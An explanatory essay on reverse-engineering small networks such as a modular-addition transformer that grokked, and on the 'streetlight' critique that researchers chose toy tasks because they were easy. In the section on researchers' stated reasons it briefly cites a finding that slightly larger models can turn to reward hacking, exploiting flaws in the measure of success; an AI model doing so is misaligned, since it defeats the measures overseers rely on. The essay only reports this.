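# The streetlight critique of toy-model interpretability research

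## How researchers reverse-engineer a small network trained on one task

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its weights and activations compute. Many researchers in the field hope it will make AI systems safer, because someone who understands a system's internal computation does not have to rely only on watching what it does. Between about 2021 and 2023, researchers reverse-engineered several very small networks, each trained on a single, precisely defined task such as adding numbers on a clock face, and published detailed accounts of how they worked. Critics have since complained that the researchers picked these tasks because they could solve them, like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. To judge the complaint, it helps to know what reverse-engineering one of these networks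 involves.

### Weights, activations and circuits

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them in stages called layers, and produces another list of numbers. The constants in this calculation are the network's weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them in many small steps to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the right answers. The loss measures the remaining error. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input. A neuron is one of these intermediate numbers, usually one that has passed through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero.

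Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, in the example below, whole numbers. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table called the embedding. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the input, and how much a head moves from one position to another depends on the tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a shared communication channel. Because the results are added, a researcher can split the network's output into contributions from each part. A final table,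 the unembedding, turns the running total into a score, or logit, for every possible answer, and the network gives the answer with the highest logit.

People design the training procedure, but nobody writes down the method that the trained network uses. Neel Nanda, who led the study described below, compared working out that method to recovering a program's source code from its compiled binary in an interview on the podcast AXRP. The binary runs, but anyone who wants to know how it works has to reconstruct the logic. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

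Researchers often explain a small network by identifying a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that they claim carries out a particular computation. They usually test this hypothesis by ablation, which means deleting or replacing part of the network and checking whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

### Modular addition and the puzzle of grokking

Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. With modulus 5 the only numbers are 0 to 4, so 3 + 4 gives 7, which wraps around to 2.

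Interpretability researchers came to this task through a strange result about learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of each table of operations like this one and tested them on the rest. The network received the numbers as bare symbols, with no information about their order. In the most dramatic example, division modulo 97, it got nearly all of its training examples right in under 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of improvement on the unseen examples for about 100,000 steps. Accuracy on those examples then began to climb and came close to perfect after nearly a million steps, a late jump the researchers called grokking.

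Grokking is puzzling because a network that already fits its training data seems to have nothing left to learn. One early suggestion was that training drifted randomly among the many weight settings that fit the data until it reached one that also worked on unseen examples. Accuracy curves cannot show whether this is right, since they look flat until accuracy on unseen examples jumps. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks, which are synthetic tasks with an exact rule.

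Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied the puzzle by looking inside a network that had grokked. Power and colleagues had used two-layer transformers, but Nanda and colleagues used one layer and trained the network to add modulo 113. They also left out layer normalisation (LayerNorm), a rescaling step that complicates the algebra, and nearly all biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its result. The input was three tokens, "a b =", and the network had to produce the answer at the equals sign. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and the dimensions they list imply roughly 226,000 weights.

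There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the training set held 30% of them. The network trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, with strong weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights that do little to lower the loss end up near zero. As expected, the network grokked. Its accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low, then rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

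### Adding by rotation

The method that Nanda and colleagues found inside the network can be pictured as rotation around a circle. The numbers 0 to 112 are spaced equally around the circle, so each corresponds to an angle. Adding b means turning by b's angle, and going past 112 leads back to 0, as the task requires. Power and colleagues had already noticed circular patterns when they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, and Nanda and colleagues later worked out how a network computes with the circle.

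The embedding converts each input number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the two coordinates of a point on a circle. The fixed angle w is k times 360/113 degrees, where k is a whole number that identifies the frequency. The numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle once when k = 1 and 14 times when k = 14.

The attention heads and the MLP then combine the coordinates of a and b into the coordinates of their sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

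cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The identities are awkward for a network to compute because they require products of two activations, whereas a layer mostly multiplies activations by fixed weights and adds the results. Attention can multiply activations together because a head scales the information it moves by an amount that depends on the input. In the main network, two of the four heads produced such products, and the other two mostly made the embedded coordinates larger.

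What remains is to score the candidate answers. The score for an answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which the network can get from one more identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them in its output weights and compute the score using only multiplication by constants and addition. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is highest when c equals a + b after any wrap-around.

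For example, with modulus 5, w = 360/5 = 72 degrees. If a = 3 and b = 4, the angle for a is 216 degrees, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and the angle for b is 288 degrees, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The first two identities then give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum, so its angle is 144 degrees. Adding the angles directly gives the same result, since 216 + 288 = 504, and 504 − 360 = 144. The score for each candidate c is the cosine of 144 − 72c degrees.

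| Candidate answer c | Angle left over | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 3 | −72° | 0.31 |
| 4 | −144° | −0.81 |

The highest score belongs to 2, which is the right answer.

A single frequency separates the right answer from its rivals by a wide margin when the modulus is 5, but not when it is 113. For example, with k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 is rotated 112/113 of a turn from the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112. That is almost a full turn, so the wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The right answer still scores highest, but training rewards a network for a much wider margin.

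The network runs the same calculation at several frequencies and adds up the scores. All the cosines peak at the right answer, while at any wrong answer some are high and others low. For instance, a candidate off by 8 scores nearly 1 at k = 14, but its score of −0.990 at k = 35 cancels that out. A candidate off by 16 scores close to 1 at both frequencies, so it takes a third frequency to lower its total. The main network used five frequencies. If their cosines had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the candidate off by 8 would score about 1.4.

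### How the researchers checked the explanation

There are many ways to add, so a method that gives the right answers may not be the one the network uses. Showing that the network uses a particular method requires evidence from its weights and activations.

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. With modulus 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies. The embedding had appreciable strength at only six of them, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). There is no reason to expect an arbitrary lookup table to be concentrated in so few frequencies.

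The output side showed the same structure. The matrix that converts neuron activations into scores has 113 rows and 512 columns, but ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its size. Each pattern corresponds to a direction among the neurons. Activations along these ten directions closely matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of the five final cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

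Individual neurons fitted somewhat less neatly. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. It explained less for the other 79, and later researchers examined how much such gaps matter.

The ablations are stronger evidence than the good fit described so far, which could in principle be a by-product of some other computation. When the researchers removed any one of the five key frequencies from the scores, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. The intact network's loss was already only about 0.00000024, so the improvement has no practical value, but it is hard to see why deleting most of the output's components would help at all unless they were noise. The researchers got a similar result one step earlier in the calculation. Keeping only the ten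 directions between the neurons and the scores halved the loss, while blocking only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than treating all 113 answers as equally likely. Finally, when they replaced the 433 well-behaved neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change.

Once they understood the finished network, the researchers returned to the puzzle of grokking. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly during training even while accuracy looks stuck. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores, and it measures how well the rotation method would do by itself at a given moment. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, and it measures how well the network can do without the rotation method, mainly by memorising.

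These measures divide the main training run into three stages. For about the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised. Excluded loss fell together with ordinary training loss, and the key frequencies played no part. From then until about epoch 9,400, ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was building the rotation circuit and increasingly relying on it, even for pairs it had already memorised. Test loss dropped only in the last stage, between then and about epoch 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the new circuit.

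The sudden jump was therefore the end of a gradual process, which counts against the idea that training found the solution by chance. Results under other training conditions also fit this account. Nanda and colleagues found that the network never grokked without weight decay or a similar form of regularisation, and that it generalised straight away when trained on 60% or more of the pairs.

The researchers computed the progress measures with frequencies they had read off the finished network, and they say they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

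Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on other networks, in case the first result was a fluke. Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights all used rotation, each with three or four key frequencies, though the frequencies differed between networks. Networks with two layers and networks trained with modulus 53 or 109 also used rotation. Nanda and colleagues report finding some version of the method in every network that they trained with weight decay and that learned to generalise. The fit varied, however. In one network, which had trained on 80% of the pairs, the sum of cosines accounted for only 64% of the variance in the scores.

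### Other solved networks

Modular addition is one of a few such cases. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the analysis to group operations, a broad class of ways to combine things, such as following one shuffle of five objects with another. They showed that the rotation method is a special case of a more general method that uses matrices. Another team took apart a tiny transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied one-layer, attention-only transformers trained to find the maximum of a list, and used an understanding of how they work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

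Researchers call these networks toy models, and they are easier to study than a commercial language model in several ways. A toy model trained on addition does nothing else, so researchers don't have to separate its addition circuit from circuits for grammar or geography. They also know the exact rule behind the data. The rule doesn't reveal the network's method, but it gives the correct output for every input and suggests which mathematics to try. In the modular addition case, researchers can run all 12,769 input pairs through the network, so they can test a claim about its behaviour on every pair rather than a sample.

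The network's small size also helps. Power and colleagues recommended such tasks partly because anyone with a single graphics processor can repeat the experiments quickly. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, several hundred thousand times as many as the network that adds modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues write that analyzing even the small network took a significant amount of manual effort.

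## What the streetlight charge claims

The complaint about toy models takes its name from an old joke. A policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. After a while, the policeman asks whether he is sure he dropped them there. The man says he dropped them in the park, but is looking here because he can see.

### What counts as the streetlight effect

The streetlight effect means searching where it is easy to look instead of where what one wants is likely to be. Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, treats it as one of the psychological biases that influence what scientists choose to study. *Big Data's Streetlight Effect*, written by an ethnographer in The New Republic, defines it more briefly as the tendency of researchers to study what is easy to study. But the joke behind the name depends on the man knowing that his keys are in the park, not under the streetlight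 where he is looking, and the shorter definition leaves that out. A critic who accuses someone of the streetlight effect therefore has to show both that they looked where they did because it was easy and that what they want is probably somewhere else.

For toy models, the keys are an understanding of large networks good enough to make AI safer, and the lit patch is a set of tiny networks trained on tasks with exact rules. Few people would deny that the tiny networks are easier to study. The dispute is over whether studying them helps anyone reach that understanding of large ones.

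This charge is easily confused with cherry-picking, which means selecting among results, as when a researcher examines a hundred neurons and prints pictures of the five that make sense. The streetlight effect arises earlier, when the researcher decides what to examine, so someone who reports every result honestly can still fall into it. Nanda and colleagues, for instance, reported a network that their explanation fitted much less well. Reporting it is evidence against cherry-picking, but has no bearing on whether modular addition was a good task to study.

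P-hacking means trying analyses until one looks impressive, then reporting it as if it were the only one tried. Choosing a task can become p-hacking if a team tries to reverse-engineer ten networks, fails on nine and writes up the tenth without mentioning the others.

Idealisation means simplifying on purpose, as physicists do when they ignore friction. Nanda and colleagues did this when they left LayerNorm out of their transformer. Idealisation does little harm as long as researchers keep track of what they left out and eventually check what happens when they put it back.

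Doing easy problems first can also be a deliberate plan, though for a while it looks the same as searching under the streetlight. But someone with a plan can say what the easy problem should teach them and when they expect to move on to a harder one.

### Casper's critique

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made the fullest early case against toy work in February 2023, in a series of blog posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He did not use the streetlight image. He started from the view that interpretability tools exist to find and fix faults in AI systems, especially faults that ordinary testing misses, and he doubted that mechanistic interpretability was getting much closer to doing so. He had four complaints about the AI safety community's interpretability work.

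Casper began with cherry-picking, mainly in earlier studies of image-recognition networks rather than toy models. Researchers had used unusually clear pictures to illustrate a technique for generating the image that most activates a neuron. Casper, who often used the technique himself, wrote that typical pictures are much harder to make sense of. He accepted that a good example helps a reader's intuition, but he objected to building a whole argument on selected examples without a systematic test. He argued that a field that judges its methods this way will tend to develop methods that do well in the best case but not in the average or worst one.

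His second complaint, about toy models and tasks, is the closest to the streetlight charge. The papers he discussed did not explain their choice of tasks, and none of the tasks seemed especially important for safety, so readers could not rule out that some of the results were effectively p-hacked. He also pointed out that a person could easily write a solution to each task, which gives researchers an unrealistic advantage in guessing what a network is doing. People use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program, so Casper expected the failures of advanced AI systems to come from mechanisms that are much harder to guess.

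The argument is strong, but the inference from a simple task to a simple mechanism is hasty. A programmer can write modular addition in one line without sines or cosines, yet the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used both. Knowing the rule still gave them a head start, and nobody has a comparable rule for what makes an essay persuasive.

The third complaint was that the work does not scale, because experts do most of it by hand. Casper told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, in May 2023 that mechanistic interpretability has two steps, coming up with a hypothesis about what the network computes and testing it. He thought researchers were making progress on testing. But he thought coming up with hypotheses was about as hard as getting a computer to write programs from a description of what they should do, a problem long known to be hard. Researchers who work on very simple tasks mostly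 avoid this difficulty, because hypotheses about those tasks are easy to come up with.

Filan was not convinced by the comparison, because someone interpreting a network can read all of its weights and so has more to go on than a programmer who starts from a description. He also suggested that partial tools might be enough, such as an equivalent of type checkers, which catch certain errors in code without explaining everything it does. Casper liked the idea but could not think of good examples. Filan then said that one reason to start with toy problems is that they may teach researchers what kinds of structure make a network easy to explain. Developers could then try to build that structure into other networks.

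Casper's last complaint was that mechanistic interpretability had not produced tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives for a real problem. He wanted benchmarks that compare interpretability tools by what they help people do, such as predicting how a system will respond to an unusual input or changing its behaviour in a controlled way. He did not claim that the toy explanations were wrong, and he singled out Nanda and colleagues as particularly thorough, seeing little room for plausible doubt about how their network worked. But he thought that correctly explaining a network nobody uses was still far from producing a useful tool.

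Casper also conceded that the field absolutely needs exploratory work, including work on toy models, and that engineers do this kind of thing all the time. But he believed that exploratory and toy work took up most of the research effort, and he thought it should not. He asked researchers who do it to explain how it could plausibly lead to something practical. If the explanation depends on further work that nobody is doing, he added, perhaps somebody should start doing it. In the interview, he argued for shifting the balance towards applications because very capable AI systems might arrive soon, and because trying to solve practical problems shows more clearly whether a field is making progress.

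### Other people who use the image

Some researchers had already applied the image to themselves. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The model usually predicts "Mary", and the researchers traced this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. In a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, they called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability". They were referring to their choice of behaviour, since GPT-2 small is an ordinary language model and not a toy model in the sense used here. They had looked for a behaviour they expected to be able to explain, and warned that it was probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general. If they are right,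 the streetlight critique can also apply to research on real language models.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "Streetlight Interpretability" as the heading of a paragraph about tasks that researchers choose for their simplicity. They worry that success on these tasks gives a misleading impression of how hard interpretability is. Casper and Nanda are both among the paper's many authors, so at least this part of the charge no longer comes only from outsiders.

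Other writers apply the charge much more broadly. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth accuses most people in AI safety of "streetlighting". His argument does not involve toy networks. He imagines two newcomers. One works on a hard problem, correctly realises she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. The other works on an easier problem, has something to show after a few months and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people who work on easy problems, even though nobody set out to avoid the hard ones.

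Wentworth's story explains how a field could drift towards easy problems, but it is not evidence that the field has done so, and he says he takes this as given. He also notes that, on his model, the easy problems could be the right ones to work on.

A commenter on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy*, a LessWrong post, compares interpretability as a whole with other AI alignment research, and suggests that people like interpretability because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback. The commenter adds that one could reasonably say researchers in the field are looking for their keys under the streetlight. On this view, the criticism would apply even to a study of the world's largest language model.

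Another commenter in the same circles has turned the charge against the theorists, complaining that they reason about toy models that assume away awkward details of the real world. The charge settles very little until the critic says what the researchers need to find and why it is probably elsewhere.

### Four claims in one

Applied to toy models, the streetlight charge combines four claims:

1. Researchers chose their tasks because they expected to be able to solve them.
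2. Success on such tasks says little about whether anyone can understand large networks.
3. People nevertheless became more confident that they could understand large networks.
4. As a result, effort meant to make AI safer went to the wrong place.

People tend to make these claims together because the first seems to lead to the others. Suppose researchers could explain only 10 of a large network's 1,000 behaviours, and were good at telling in advance which 10. They would publish ten successes from ten attempts, and their record would look as good as if they could explain all 1,000. All ten explanations could be correct, but the success rate would be no guide to the other 990. Anyone who treated it as one would become too confident and might put money and people into the wrong projects.

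However, each claim could be true even if the others were false. A problem chosen because it is solvable can still have an informative answer. Geneticists chose to work on fruit flies largely because flies are cheap and breed quickly, and much of what they learned about inheritance also holds for people. Similarly, a student might pick modular addition because it looks solvable, discover something that large networks also do, and draw only modest conclusions from it.

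Toy results could also fail to carry over when nobody picked the task for its solvability. Later in his series, Casper published two small networks and challenged others to recover the rule behind their training labels. The participants didn't choose the task, but Casper still called it a toy problem, and solving it might reveal little about a large language model. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a November 2025 survey of the field, likewise warns separately about "cherry-picked" achievements and about toy findings that may not apply to large networks.

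A rise in confidence may be justified. If success on toy models were informative about large networks, people should become more confident when they see it. Their confidence is a mistake only if it goes beyond the evidence.

The claim about misplaced effort is also independent of the others. Someone could believe that toy findings carry over perfectly and that everyone judges them soberly, yet still think the effort was misplaced because AI safety depends mainly on problems unrelated to reading a network's internals. A critic could also be right about the tasks, the evidence and the overconfidence but wrong about the effort, if only a few people worked on toy models or if they learned skills there that they later used on something more important.

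Defenders of interpretability can therefore accept part of the charge. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Stanford professor Christopher Potts answers the field's critics and argues that it is worth pursuing, but he also urges his colleagues to analyse problems that matter instead of choosing only toy problems that illustrate a method.

### When the light is the right place to look

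The drunk man is foolish to search under the streetlight because he knows his keys are in the park. Someone less certain where the keys are can sensibly search the lit area first.

Suppose someone looks for many sets of lost keys and spends one hour on each. Nine sets in ten are in the dark, and the rest are under the light. If a set is in the dark, an hour of searching there has a 0.05 chance of finding it. An hour in the dark therefore succeeds with a chance of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and 100 hours yield 4.5 sets on average.

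An hour under the light may do better than this. If the searcher has, say, a 0.9 chance of finding keys that are there, the chance of success is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, twice that of an hour in the dark. The searcher should then choose the light, even though any given set of keys is probably elsewhere. The best place to search is the one with the highest chance of containing the keys multiplied by the chance of finding them if they are there.

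Critics of toy models will reply that nobody will make an AI system safer just by knowing how a tiny network adds. If they are right, studying toy models is worthwhile only if it makes researchers better at studying larger models that are harder to understand. It might do this by helping them develop methods that also work on those models, or by teaching them what to look for.

Suppose she spends the first 10 of her 100 hours this way. To break even, she has to find 4.5 sets in the remaining 90 hours, so 90 × 0.9 × p has to reach 4.5, where p is her new chance of finding keys that are in the dark. So p has to rise from 0.05 to about 0.056. The required p rises quickly if she stays under the light for longer.

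| Hours under the light | Hours left for the dark | Chance she needs in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.056 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.100 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.250 |

Ten hours of practice make up for the search time they use if they make her about a ninth better, while 80 hours have to make her five times as good. This is one way to understand why Casper could welcome some toy work and still object to its taking up most of the field's effort. If the searcher has 1,000 hours in total, 10 hours of practice only have to raise p to 0.0505, so people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to be impatient with toy models than people who expect it in fifty years.

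Defenders of toy models claim that studying them improves the search by giving researchers methods, ideas and skills that help with large networks. Nobody knows the real values of the numbers in this example, but it does show what the two sides need to argue about. Even if the answers about large networks were never in the toy models, critics still have to show that the improvement was too small to justify the time spent.

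The chance of finding anything in the dark may also be close to zero. In that case, even a large relative improvement in that chance may not help, and searching is only useful in the light. Noam Chomsky told the joke to make this point about science in general. In his view, scientists have no choice but to look where the light is.

### An experiment with mountains and gems

The arithmetic so far covers a single searcher, but a group of researchers can also get stuck under a streetlight, even when every member behaves sensibly. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model, a laboratory game and data on genetics research to study how this happens.

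The game ran online in December 2024 with 180 participants, who played in groups of five for 720 rounds in total. In each round, the group faced five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond. Players knew that a mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz and a 20% chance for each of the other two gems. They also knew what the gems were worth, for example 1, 6 and 11. Players took turns choosing a mountain, and then everyone saw which gems the group had found. They then chose again, with the gems in the same places. In the basic version, several players could choose the same mountain and each received the gem's full value.

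In some rounds the researchers told players, accurately and at no charge, what was in one of the mountains before anyone chose. Compared with rounds that started with no information, revealing a topaz made no significant difference, revealing a diamond raised earnings sharply, and revealing a ruby, the middling prize, lowered group earnings by about 5%. After seeing a ruby, groups explored a smaller share of the unknown mountains, down 38.6 percentage points, and were 56% less likely to find the diamond in rounds that had one.

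One of the researchers' numerical examples shows why. Suppose each mountain holds a gem worth 0, 6 or 15, with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%, and all five players know where a 6 is. A player who takes the 6 twice earns 12. If she first tries an unknown mountain while the others take the 6, she can expect 3.6. On her second turn she takes the 15 if she found it and the 6 if she didn't, which is worth 7.8 on average. Her expected total is 11.4, so she does better by staying with the 6. But if she explored, each of the other four players could expect to gain 1.8 from what she learned. Each player would like somebody else to explore, so nobody does, and they all earn 12. With no information at the start, they would have spread out over the five mountains and earned an average of about 14.6 each.

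Competition weakens the effect. When a mountain paid at most three players, revealing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, although groups still explored about 20 percentage points less. When a mountain paid only one player, the effect disappeared.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases between 1980 and 2019. Diseases for which scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to see a major breakthrough afterwards than diseases whose early candidates had all looked poor. The early find delayed a breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. Because promising genes are not randomly distributed across diseases, the researchers also used a source of variation that has little to do with the disease itself, namely which human genes have a counterpart in mice and are therefore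 cheaper to study, and the result held up.

Something like this could happen in interpretability. Once Nanda and colleagues had shown that a Fourier transform could be used to analyze a network trained on modular addition, a similar study of a similar network became a fairly safe project. A researcher might reasonably choose it and hope that somebody else would try the harder problem. Follow-up work also earns decent credit, as it does in the basic version of the game. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-on scientific projects receive about 79% as many citations as comparable projects that were first.

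However, the game differs from interpretability research in ways that matter for the charge. All five mountains were equally easy to explore, so the game cannot show whether people pick problems because they are solvable, only what they do once somebody has found a decent prize. The players also knew the odds of finding a diamond, whereas nobody knows the odds of fully understanding a large language model. Most importantly, a player who took the ruby learned nothing about the other mountains, so the game cannot test the claim by defenders of toy models that working on them teaches researchers how to explore elsewhere.

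## Whether the tasks were chosen because they could be solved

The first of the four claims is about motives, so the evidence for it is mostly what researchers wrote when they published and what they have said since. Casper's complaint that researchers did not explain their choice of tasks is fair for the paper on modular addition, where Nanda and colleagues do not list the tasks they passed over. But most researchers who studied toy models did explain what they wanted to learn from a task, even if they did not explain how they chose it.

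### The reasons researchers gave

Nanda and colleagues wanted progress measures for abrupt changes in what neural networks can do as they grow or train for longer. Some of these changes are worrying. The paper cites a finding that making a model as little as 30% larger can lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the measure of success. Grokking is an abrupt change that the researchers could study in a network small enough to analyze in detail. The paper is therefore relevant to safety because of grokking rather than addition, and any other task on which a small network groks would have served the same purpose.

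The team settled the details partly for convenience. Tom Lieberum, one of the authors, produced grokking in a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm and noticed periodic patterns inside it early in the project, which suggested that the network was orderly. Nanda said on AXRP that a prime modulus makes things a bit cleaner, though he doubted that it was necessary.

Chughtai and colleagues chose group operations to test universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Testing it requires many related tasks, which groups supply. For their most detailed analysis, they picked the group formed by the 120 ways of reordering five objects, because every finite group can be found inside a group of reorderings, which makes such groups in a sense the most fundamental. Power and colleagues had already trained networks on this task in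 the grokking experiments, but Nanda's rotation method did not cover it. In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview on The Inside View, Nanda recalled having no idea how networks did it.

The streetlight critique only partly fits this study. Chughtai and colleagues were testing universality, an assumption on which much toy-model research depends, although they did so by comparing small networks with one another. They wrote that if universality holds, lessons from small networks will transfer to the large ones people use, and that if it fails, researchers should turn to automated methods that work on large models directly. But they also wrote that the field had increasingly shifted towards toy models that are easier to interpret, which fits the critique well.

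The network that classifies brackets came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its researchers first took the network apart in unpublished work, then used it as a test case in *Causal Scrubbing*, along with a small language model. That paper tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs that the network should treat alike if the explanation is right, and then checking whether the network still performs well. *Compact Proofs* similarly used the transformers that find the maximum of a list to try out proofs about accuracy. Both methods are easier to try out on a network whose workings are already fairly clear, so an easy task is a natural choice.

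The remaining case started from a difficulty with real language models, in which many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A suspected cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. But Nanda explained to The Inside View that nobody had seen this happen. So Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), looked for any setting at all in which superposition would be useful to a network. In one version, the network had to compress 20 numbers, most of them zero at any given time, into five dimensions and then recover them. Nanda, who was not an author, said he would probably have predicted that this would fail because it was so far from real models, and that he would have been wrong.

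| What the network does | What the researchers wanted from it | What made it easier to analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Adds modulo 113 | An explanation of grokking | One layer, no LayerNorm, almost no biases, a prime modulus |
| Combines elements of a group | A family of related tasks for testing universality | One layer of neurons and no attention in the main network |
| Classifies strings of brackets | A test case for causal scrubbing | Three layers with two heads each, and only random strings in the tests |
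| Finds the maximum of a list | A test case for proofs about accuracy | One layer, attention only |
| Compresses and recovers a list of numbers | A setting in which superposition occurs | Artificial, independent features and almost no nonlinearity |

The middle column is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people picked these tasks only because they could solve them, but the right-hand column supports it, since each team worked with a network simple enough to analyse. The two columns are compatible because a researcher can start with a real question and still pick the setting that looks most manageable from those in which it arises.

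The evidence also varies by task. The stated reason explains why the researchers chose tasks like modular addition and group operations, but for the bracket network and the maximum of a list, it explains only why they needed a small network, and many other tasks would have done just as well. Casper's complaint is strongest for these last two. When a method works on a test case its inventors picked, readers would want to know which others they considered.

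### Interpretability on easy mode

Nanda has been unusually open about how much ease mattered in his choice to study grokking. On AXRP, he recalled having no idea what was happening and thinking that he should be able to reverse-engineer such a tiny model. On The Inside View, he described the networks as tiny models on clean tasks and said that if any mystery was made for mechanistic interpretability, it was this one.

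In a later comment reviewing *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the blog post in which he had first described the work, he wrote that he had "semi-accidentally" picked a problem that people cared about for other reasons and that was unusually easy to interpret. "Semi-accidentally" suggests less planning than the interviews do. He gave all three accounts after the project had succeeded, and people tend to remember their reasons for starting something as tidier once it has worked. But in all three he said that he found grokking puzzling and expected a small network to be tractable.

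The clearest evidence for the claim is a list of open problems that Nanda published for people entering the field. He described work on algorithmic tasks as "interpretability on easy mode" because the rules are known and the networks are tiny and do only one task. He graded the problems by difficulty, from A for the easiest. Modular subtraction got an A because it is so similar to modular addition, while adding five-digit numbers got a B and multiplying them got a C. For readers who wanted to find their own task, he suggested the easy section of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises.

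He also advised readers to shrink the network before analysing it. He told them to check whether the next smallest model can also do the task, and to try removing layers, LayerNorm or the MLP. This is partly good practice, since a layer the task doesn't need only adds parts to explain. But someone who follows the advice will end up studying the simplest network that can do the task, and commercial models aren't trained that way.

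Nanda recommended algorithmic tasks mainly as a place to start and practise, and wrote that he was less excited about them than about some other categories on his list. Recommending easy tasks for practice doesn't imply that they are what the field is about. For research, he suggested starting with something confusing, such as grokking, and finding the smallest setting that still shows it. The researcher would then take the network apart, work out which lessons should hold more widely, and check them on larger models or different tasks. He warned that a toy model can be too simple to be interesting or too complex to be tractable.

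Under this plan, researchers choose a task based on the puzzle they want to explain, then make the network small enough to solve. The modular addition study roughly followed this plan, at least up to the last step. A project that starts from a LeetCode exercise does not, because nothing about the exercise is confusing until someone trains a network on it. So the claim that tasks were chosen because they could be solved is probably more accurate for the follow-up projects that newcomers took from lists of suggested projects than for the study that inspired them.

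Another reason Nanda gave for choosing tasks with known answers is that they let researchers check whether a method for testing explanations works. This is a good reason, but at the outset the researcher knows only what the network should output, not how it produces that output, which is what an explanation has to match. Chughtai and colleagues could compare their networks with a known algorithm only because they believed they had already worked it out.

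### Does an easy task give the answer away?

Casper's objection that these tasks have trivial solutions does not depend on why researchers chose them. If a person can write a program for the task, researchers can use it as a ready-made hypothesis about the network. They have no such program for the problems that people need neural networks to solve.

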